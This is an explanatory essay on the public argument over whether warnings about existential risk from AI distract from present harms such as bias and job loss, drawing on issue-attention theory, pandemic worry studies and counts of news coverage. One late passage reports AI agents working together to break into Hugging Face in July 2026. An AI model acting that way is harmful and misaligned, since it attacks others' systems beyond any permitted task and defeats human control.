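# Public attention to AI safety on social media, and whether online arguments distract from real risks

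## The dispute over attention and how it began

The dispute over attention to AI risk is a public argument, mostly among people who think artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, about which of its dangers deserve attention from the public and politicians. Some worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Others worry most about present harms, which AI already causes or is close to causing, such as biased decisions, fraud, false information, lost jobs and damage to users' mental health. Since 2023, people in each group have accused the other of diverting attention from the real problem, and some onlookers have complained that the argument itself hinders policymaking. These are all forms of the distraction claim, the idea that attention to one thing reduces attention to another, which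 people have asserted far more often than they have tested.

### Two groups of researchers

Research on present harms is usually called AI ethics. It studies AI systems already in use and the people they affect. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes typical concerns, including racist policing, hiring systems that mark down résumés with feminine-coded wording, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Well-known figures include Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app.

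Research on existential risk from AI is usually called AI safety. Its central questions are whether people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and what developers and governments would have to do beforehand. Two non-profits in this field, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the statements that started the public dispute.

The groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed both statements, and Fortune (2023) notes that he had spoken for years about unstable job markets, automated weapons and biased data sets. Brauner and Chan write as safety researchers in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* but also argue for discussing present harms, and Chan works on both the technical and social sides of AI safety. Some institutions have also tried to cover both subjects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence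 in Cambridge has aimed to address short-term and long-term risks since it opened in 2016.

### The statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, let them take over all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. Two of these four questions concern present or near-present harms, and the letter's demands included watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. The Future of Life Institute's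 *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

The letter's references included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, the four endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but argued that hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. The harms they listed were exploited workers and mass theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse,"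 they wrote. Their reply is one of the earliest statements of the distraction claim in this dispute. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of those ongoing harms, which is hard to reconcile with its passages on watermarks and liability but more defensible as a complaint about emphasis.

Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, had signed the letter.

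Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI, then left Google. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* also cites his age and a change of mind about how human and digital intelligence compare. His concerns extended beyond superintelligence, and when asked about the risks in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he named fake news, polarisation and lost jobs.

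Other researchers have since resigned with public warnings, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic among them in September 2026, but Hinton's departure reopened an old wound. Google had pushed out Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Mitchell soon after her. Mitchell told the Associated Press, in the report that Fortune carried, that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography to worry about something farther off. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker recalled no sign of support from him when she and others were organising inside Google. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, and Whittaker replied that the harms were existential for the people who suffered them. The 

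The Daily Dot reported that many people in technology were saying online that women had raised the alarm while still in their jobs and had lost those jobs. So part of the anger was about who gets heard, which counting news articles by subject won't capture.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The stated purpose was to make such worries easier to voice. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the leaders of Meta did not. The statement does not mention present harms, but in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, asks governments to confront the threat to human existence while they deal with misuse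 and misinformation. Few critics acknowledged this. The signatures of people who were selling AI drew suspicion at once, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) discussed whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

In June, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and not constructive. In October, Buolamwini argued that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. That same month, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a joint letter calling for laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

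When these critics wrote "hypothetical" or "science fiction", they were judging the AI of 2023. Their words are evidence of how the dispute began, not of what AI can do today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes how policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of international meetings on AI safety.

### Three versions of the distraction claim

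The most common version of the argument is that attention to existential risk displaces attention to present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, defends it at greatest length. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Making extinction a global priority would therefore take effort away from privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on workers. They add that rules designed for a future superintelligence might fit present problems badly. For instance, limits on publishing AI models openly could hamper efforts to increase transparency or counter monopolies. They also concede that talk of rogue AI draws the attention of politicians and the public to AI safety, which is awkward for their argument because that attention might then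 spread to present harms.

To test this version, a researcher would have to check whether growing attention to existential risk has reduced the attention, money or time given to present harms, an effect called crowding out. The researcher could reasonably count news articles, searches, grants and bills, but a simple before-and-after comparison could miss the effect. AI as a whole drew much more interest after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so coverage of bias could have grown in 2023 but less than it would have without the warnings about existential risk.

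The reverse claim, that attention to present harms displaces attention to existential risk, has fewer outspoken defenders. Price and Connelly (2023) come close to it in *Nature and the Machines*. Huw Price is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly was its director at the time. They accuse *Nature* and other critics of wanting to push existential risk aside in favour of immediate risks. They mainly argue that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. As an example, they recall the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986, and the managers who overruled them. But they also call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They object to a deliberate effort to change the subject,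 and do not claim that concern about bias by itself drives out concern about extinction.

Evidence for this reverse version would have to show attention to present harms rising first and attention to existential risk falling as a result. The Paris summit may not be an example, though it resembles one. Brookings reports that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative. If that is why they dropped it, they might have done so even with no present harms on the agenda.

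Aidan Gomez has made the third complaint, that the quarrel displaces policy work. He heads the AI company Cohere and co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In May 2023 he told the Associated Press that talk of AI setting off an extinction-level event was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts", and a month later he called it absurd to spend all of the public's time debating whether humans would go extinct. His remarks are imperfect evidence for the complaint because he blames the people who raise extinction rather than both sides of the argument, and because he runs a company that regulation would affect.

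Testing his complaint would require records of what hearings covered, how officials and advocates spent their time, and whether bills stalled when the argument was loudest. Counting articles about bias and articles about extinction would not test it, because an article about the quarrel mentions both. The complaint could hold even if neither risk displaced the other. Fortune's reporting from the same week in May is weak evidence against it, since one week shows little. The White House called in chief executives that week to discuss both near-term and long-term risks, and European lawmakers were speeding up their negotiations on AI rules.

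Whether any version follows from the mere fact that attention is finite is a matter of logic, separate from these records.

### Attention, concern and salience

People on every side also confuse attention, concern and salience. Attention is how much people read, post, search or report about a subject, whatever they think of it. Concern is how worried they say they are when asked. Salience is how important they consider the subject compared with others, for instance when deciding how to vote.

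A shop assistant might tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, though she has never read an article about it and votes for whichever party she trusts on prices. Her concern is high, her attention is almost zero, and the salience of AI for her is low. Her neighbour may read arguments about extinction on his phone every evening because he finds them funny, so he gives the subject plenty of attention but has no concern about it.

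Confusing concern with attention makes polls easy to misread. The Center for AI Safety backed its extinction statement with a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed AI threatened humanity's future. The poll measured concern, but not whether those people had read anything on the subject or would prioritize it over another issue when voting. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, supposed that such polls came out as they did because famous people kept repeating the warning. He may have been right, but a poll of concern alone cannot show where the concern came from. The distraction claim is mainly about attention, and the money and law-making that may follow it, so a finding that people remain worried about bias while they hear about extinction is only indirect evidence about that claim.

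### The labels, and why the quarrel lives on X

"Doomer" is the usual word for someone who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe. Opponents use it more than the people it describes, and it suggests gloom or hysteria. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) instead uses "doomsayers", and argues that their warnings sell so well that they push aside threats happening now. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, uses "doomer" for the narrative that Whittaker opposes. An "accelerationist" wants AI development to go faster and regards most calls for caution as an obstacle. Some people use that label proudly, often in the short form "e/acc", for effective accelerationism.

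The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" leave out much of the dispute. Whittaker and Gebru reject the doomers' forecasts, but they want much tighter control of AI companies, which accelerationists strongly oppose. Anyone who sorts posts into these two groups will misclassify the researchers who study present harms or leave them out.

X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, became the main venue probably because the participants were already there, along with the journalists who wrote about them. Gebru and Bender attacked the pause letter on it, and Hinton used it to explain his resignation. When *Nature* published its editorial, the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) could report that "AGI Doomster Twitter" was upset, and expect readers to know whom it meant. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

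Posts are also public, short and easy to quote, so they spread beyond social media. After the extinction statement, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from their own practices, including data theft and energy use. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted the tweet in its story on the statement, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* then quoted it in an article on press coverage of the statement.

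## Theories of limited attention and the argument from distraction

Both sides of this dispute accept that attention is limited. People can read only so much in a day, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. For the distraction claim to hold, the attention one subject gains must also come from a particular rival, when it could just as well come from somewhere else. Social scientists studied this problem decades before anyone argued about AI, mostly by looking at pollution, wars and recessions.

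### How subjects compete for attention

The best-known account is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs thought that many domestic problems in the United States go through five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Conditions may already be bad and specialists are alarmed, but most people have not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery. Often after a dramatic event, the public suddenly notices the problem and feels confident that society can solve it quickly.
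3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Decline. People become discouraged or bored, or avoid the subject because it is unpleasant to think about.
5. Post-problem. Interest returns only in short bursts, but the agencies and programmes that date from the height of the alarm usually survive.

Competition between issues plays only a small part in Downs's account. He noted that by the time interest in one problem is declining, the public has usually just discovered a more exciting one, but he expected interest to fade in any case. If coverage of biased algorithms fell in the same months that coverage of extinction rose, the fall could be due to crowding out, as a critic might argue, or to the ordinary fatigue Downs described. The coverage trends alone would not show which explanation was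 right.

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave competition a much larger role in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), and doubted that each problem has its own natural life history. They described public arenas, such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and research communities, each with a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper's capacity is its column inches, a committee's is its hearing days, and a foundation's is its budget. Many more problems exist than the arenas can hold, so the people who run an arena must choose among them, and they tend to favour problems that are dramatic, new and in tune with current politics. Attention in one arena can also lead to attention in another, as when a hearing generates a week of news stories.

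Hilgartner and Bosk described competition both between different problems and between different ways of framing the same problem. Existential risk and present harms could compete in either way, depending on the arena. An editor who wants one AI story this week may treat extinction and biased hiring software as two versions of the same subject and have to choose between them. An employment tribunal or a biosecurity agency would never weigh one against the other. So one AI concern is most likely to crowd out another where someone has set aside a fixed amount of time or space for AI as a topic.

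Jian-Hua Zhu went furthest, in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). His subject was agenda-setting, the influence of media coverage on which subjects the public and politicians treat as important. Most earlier studies had followed one subject at a time. Zhu proposed a zero-sum model, in which the public agenda has a fixed size and a subject can rise only if others fall, and he applied it to the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit. The constraint behind any zero-sum model is easy to write down:

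s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1, and therefore Δs₁ + Δs₂ + … + Δsₙ = 0

Here n is the number of subjects, s₁ is the share of all public attention that goes to subject 1, and Δs₁ is the change in that share from one period to the next. If the shares always add up to one, the changes must sum to zero. A full model must also specify which subjects people leave and which they move to, for instance by assuming that coverage of a war draws people who had been thinking about the deficit.

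The constraint is true of shares of attention by definition, so it is less informative than it looks. When a pollster asks for the single most important problem facing the country, every extra answer for one subject is one fewer for the rest. But the total hours people spend reading news can still grow or shrink. The constraint also leaves open which subjects lose attention. If AI gains two percentage points, they might come from inflation or football, and attention to present harms from AI might rise as well.

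### Shares and amounts: an example

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI holds 4 percent of public attention and that existential risk makes up a tenth of that. For simplicity, suppose also that the rest goes to present harms, which then get 3.6 percent of public attention. If a prominent warning raises existential risk to 40 percent of the attention AI receives, present harms could gain or lose attention, depending on how much attention to AI rises overall.

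| Situation | AI, share of all attention | Existential risk, share of AI | Existential risk, share of all attention | Present harms, share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| AI rises a little | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Break-even | 6% | 40% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| AI doubles | 8% | 40% | 3.2% | 4.8% |

If AI's share of all attention doubles from 4 to 8 percent while present harms fall from 90 to 60 percent of that share, people read a third more about present harms than before. If AI's share rises only to 5 percent, present harms get less attention in total as well as a smaller part of the attention to AI. In general, present harms get T × (1 − x) of all attention, where T is AI's share and x is the part of that share that goes to existential risk. They get as much attention as before if T grows by the same factor by which (1 − x) shrinks.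 Here (1 − x) falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so T has to grow by half, from 4 to 6 percent.

People on both sides could cite the "AI doubles" row, one pointing to the smaller share and the other to the larger amount, but neither figure would show what the warning caused. If a popular new chatbot would have taken AI to 7 percent that month without any warning, with existential risk still at a tenth of that, present harms would have had 6.3 percent. The warning would then have reduced attention to present harms by 1.5 points, even though it ended up higher than it started. If AI would otherwise have stayed at 4 percent, the same warning increased attention to present harms by 1.2 points. In practice, a lot of attention to AI also goes to products and share prices, so both kinds of risk could gain attention that would otherwise have gone to those topics.

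### Attention and worry during the pandemic

A related theory in psychology, Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to fit, since both Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh found that people became less concerned about climate change as the economy got worse.

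COVID-19 was a much better test, because it became an enormous new worry within weeks, for reasons unrelated to climate campaigning. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, tested Weber's hypothesis alongside a "finite pool of attention", the idea that paying more attention to one threat means paying less to others. They compared what people in the United States, Italy and China reported about their own attention and worry with Twitter posts and news coverage. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

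In an earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) reported collecting about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles between December 2019 and August 2020. Some respondents answered more than once, and when they became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too, so worry seemed to spread from one threat to another. Respondents saw some similarity between the two threats, but this did not fully explain the pattern.

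Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with a simpler method in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

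Attention to climate change, however, fell. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 percent from March to August. In principle, the share could have fallen only because the total number of tweets grew, but Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh's *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) makes that unlikely, at least for Twitter as a whole. They found that discussion of climate change decreased even though more people were using Twitter each day, and that it was lower on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths.

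Smirnov and Hsieh read their result as support for the finite pool of worry, partly because of the tone of the tweets. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, climate tweets from the worst periods of the pandemic also contained less fear and anger. This complicates the claim that only attention moved. But the users who tweet about a subject change from month to month, and if the most anxious ones had switched to COVID-19, the remaining tweets would have sounded calmer without anybody worrying less. The surveys avoid this problem by going back to the same people, so they are better evidence about worry. However, Evensen and colleagues mostly asked what people believed about climate change, which is not quite the same as how it made them feel.

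The pandemic studies therefore give some support to the claim that one danger can displace another in public discussion. They also show that people's worry can hold steady while their attention falls, so a poll that measures only worry cannot refute the claim.

It is harder to say how well this applies to AI. Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention fell for climate change and terrorism, which had little to do with the virus. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose, presumably because lockdowns closed businesses. Extinction and biased hiring software involve the same technology, so they seem more like COVID-19 and unemployment than like COVID-19 and terrorism. But warnings about superintelligence don't make hiring software more biased in the way that lockdowns put people out of work. The climate studies don't show which comparison is closer.

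### The distraction argument in premises

The critics of 2023 made their case in tweets, interviews and opinion columns, and seldom spelled out each step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it as an argument with two premises.

1. The discussion of existential risk has four effects: (a) more hype about AI and more investment in it; (b) technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
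2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion that discussion of existential risk distracts from those harms follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 contains four empirical claims about cause and effect. Premise 2 is largely empirical too, although it looks more like a definition. More investment in AI, for example, might or might not take effort away from work on bias.

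For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew interest and money to generative AI, and that the resulting faster development made more people worry about existential risk. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI*, likewise attributes the jump in interest in existential risk in spring 2023 largely to the release of GPT-4 and the public warnings that followed.

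On the executives, they reply that powerful companies have always had a large say in the rules that govern them, and that tobacco and energy firms used this influence to play down risks. They find little evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. One of their examples is that OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This example is weaker than they suggest, because a company could silence its staff about specific problems and still talk in public about distant ones. On the politicians, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Examples like this show that talk of extinction has not displaced all legislation on present harms, but we cannot learn from them how many such bills there would have been if nobody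 had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who cares most about bias might spend money removing toxic material from training data, and one who fears a loss of control might think that money wasted. Risto Uuk, the second of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check each step of its reasoning.

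A critic could also drop premise 1 and keep most of the argument, because if attention is scarce, the argument does not depend on hype or self-interested executives. Richards and colleagues argue this in Noema, adding a limit on attention itself to the limits on laws, research and funding. People also take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public attention concentrates on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues write that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from current problems. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but which governments spend little on, because the probability is low and other problems are more pressing. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they do not think it should be a global priority.

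The part about cues is plausible, and it explains why attention might swing much further than the evidence does, which scarcity alone does not explain. But the word "necessarily" is too strong. Richards and colleagues expect the subject of extinction to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as well. If the loss is spread over so many subjects, biased algorithms could lose little attention, and people who follow the crowd towards AI might learn about them. The argument depends on the unstated premise that the attention comes mainly from present harms caused by AI, and Richards and colleagues give no evidence for it.

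The opposite view is that worries about AI reinforce each other. Learning about a new danger from a technology does not normally make its other dangers seem smaller, and it may well make people more suspicious of the whole technology. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments fit this view at the level of individual opinion: they found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Measures can also overlap, since tougher oversight of AI companies would probably help with several risks at once. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues that safety work with visible short-term benefits can win support for long-term work, although a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive if it crowds out other research.

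Reinforcement also has limits. Listing many worries often backfires in politics, because an opponent can attack the one that sounds silliest and ignore the rest. The benefits may be uneven too. Halting the development of more powerful AI would prevent some future fraud and job losses along with the larger danger, whereas fixing biased hiring software would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Somebody who fears extinction could therefore accept that attention to one risk spreads to another and still resent money spent on problems like biased hiring.

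### Recent versions of the argument

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has made the most careful recent case that work on present harms conflicts with work on long-term safety. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and agree that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

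A longtermist of this kind multiplies the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake. If extinction would prevent almost endless future generations from living, even a 1 percent chance of it outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today, including discrimination and human rights violations, however well documented. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities come from surveys of expert opinion about something that has never happened, and that rights do not fit into such a calculation. They conclude that the two perspectives remain at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other".

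This is a better argument than the claim that attention is scarce, because it explains why people who rank risks this way would consistently choose the same side when they had to choose. But it applies only to those people, and many warnings do not depend on future generations. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance means an expected loss of 800 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. A critic has to dispute the 10 percent estimate to reject that ranking.

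Loi and colleagues also suggest that talk of existential risk suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current business. That looked more convincing in 2025 than it does now. In 2026, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that the latest warnings were a "massive failure" if they were marketing, because politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed to grow quickly and prepare to sell shares to the public.

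New versions of the distraction argument appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the news. In the Semafor article *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argued that people who blindly believe warnings that AI could kill us will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. His objection is to believing the warnings blindly, so a reader who treats them as one possibility among several could still pay attention to the other risks.

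Other critics that month were more generous to the people giving the warnings, accepting that they were sincere and that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks. But these critics still thought the warnings were wrong and did not make AI safer, because the media give the most attention to the most visceral claim. Their main example was a real attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hardly anyone outside the field seemed to notice the attack, but one departing researcher's later posts about extinction spread widely.

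This is quite persuasive evidence that news organisations prefer drama, as Hilgartner and Bosk would have predicted, but it is poor evidence of displacement, because the attack had already failed to attract much attention before Coxon resigned. The example also shows how hard it can be to sort events into present harms and existential risk. The break-in was a real incident involving existing systems, but Big Technology treats it as a glimpse of how smarter AI might one day harm humanity.

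Big Technology objects to the quarrel itself, arguing that only two opinions seemed to be getting through to the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing. It argues that this was a recipe for terrible policy. This is the clearest recent statement of the version of the distraction argument in which the quarrel displaces policy work, but so far it is a prediction without examples. Prospect is more concerned with who gets heard. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the news constructs expertise, and complains that interviewers treat people from the industry with amazement but ignore critics or label them "sceptics".

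### False warnings and warnings that displace others

Many of these writers complain both that the warning is false and that it takes attention from something else. These complaints are independent. A horoscope may be false without distracting its readers from anything that matters. A fire alarm interrupts a maths lesson whether or not the school is on fire, and the interruption is justified if it is. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* makes both complaints when it says that extravagant scenarios "obscure more immediate and important risks". The claim that they obscure other risks is about attention, but whether those risks are more important depends on how likely the scenarios are.

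Calling something a distraction therefore involves both a factual claim and a judgement. Researchers can test the factual claim by counting articles or running experiments, but the judgement depends on the size of the risks, which a count of articles doesn't measure. Suppose a study found that warnings about extinction had cut coverage of biased algorithms by a fifth. Hubinger could reply that a warning about a 10 percent chance of everyone dying justified the lost coverage. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would disagree. If the study found no fall in coverage, neither would have reason to change their estimate of the risk.

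Most of the dispute would disappear if the two sides agreed on how large the risks are. They could then argue about hearings and budgets as people who care about different diseases do, without accusing each other of changing the subject. But two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may still disagree about whether one more hearing would reduce it, and Bender's objection about whose expertise counts does not depend on the estimate.

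## Counts of news coverage of AI risk

The simplest way to look for crowding out is to count news articles and see whether coverage of present harms fell, in number or as a share of the news, as coverage of extinction grew. Researchers have counted articles about AI for years, but mostly to answer other questions, such as whether journalists are too easy on the industry. Their figures are only indirect evidence about crowding out, and their reliability depends on how each researcher counted.

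### How researchers count articles

A researcher counting news coverage first has to choose which outlets to include. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out that the *New York Times* was the main source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, although most people get their news from free websites. They instead used 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. Their sample is closer to what the public reads, but it omits the subscription newspapers that officials and experts may follow more closely.

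The search terms come next, and the same study shows why they matter. Ryazanov and colleagues searched for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Once they had removed duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI and another 209 that mentioned ChatGPT but never AI. All 209 must date from after the release, because nobody was writing about ChatGPT before it. With "AI" as the only search term, the monthly average rises from 132 articles to 842, a factor of 6.4. If we add the other 209 articles, the factor is 6.6. A search for "ChatGPT" alone would have been far worse, since it would have found nothing in the first six months and missed between a quarter and a half of the later AI articles on most of the sites. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which the monthly averages do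 not support.)

Someone then has to code the articles, which means sorting them into categories such as "job losses" or "loss of control". Graduate students or paid crowd workers used to do this by reading them. Since about 2023, researchers have often used a language model instead and checked a sample of its answers by hand.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used this approach on a very large scale in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a free index of online news from around the world, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did most of the later sorting, and few of the original articles remained at the end.

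| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| GDELT results for 41 AI keywords | 1,218,058 |
| From national news outlets | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a usable rating of political bias | 163,314 |
| Full text retrieved | 42,853 |
| GPT-4o finds some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| GPT-4o finds a negative effect | 16,312 |
| Negative effects include existential risk | about 1,180 |

Paywalls and dead links caused the biggest loss after the first stage, so the sample again favours free news. The bottom rows also show that the percentage depends heavily on the denominator, so a critic and a defender of the extinction warnings could each pick the figure that suited them. Existential risk appears in 7.24 percent of the articles that report some harm from AI, but in under 3 percent of all the AI articles whose text Allaham and colleagues retrieved. Articles mentioning it would be a tiny fraction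 of a percent of everything those outlets published.

The language model also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and almost always agreed with each other. GPT-4o did much worse, with an average F1 score of 0.60 against their answers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or adds wrong ones. GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues reported results only for the six categories, including existential risk, in which it had caught at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found. The 7.24 percent is therefore a rough estimate and isn't accurate to two decimal places.

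### Coverage before ChatGPT

The longest count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched every article the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and extracted the roughly 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three crowd workers rated how relevant and how optimistic each paragraph was, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

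The share of *Times* articles that mentioned AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that included fears of losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s to the end of the period. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew in the later years.

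The tripling is based on very few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because mentions were so rare, they counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were wrongly included. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, more than 40 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The direction of the trend is probably right, but I would not rely on its size.

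By 2018, critics of AI coverage usually complained that companies dominated it. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets, a total of 760 articles according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* Nearly 60 percent of the articles covered new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The subjects ranged from smartphones to sex robots. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

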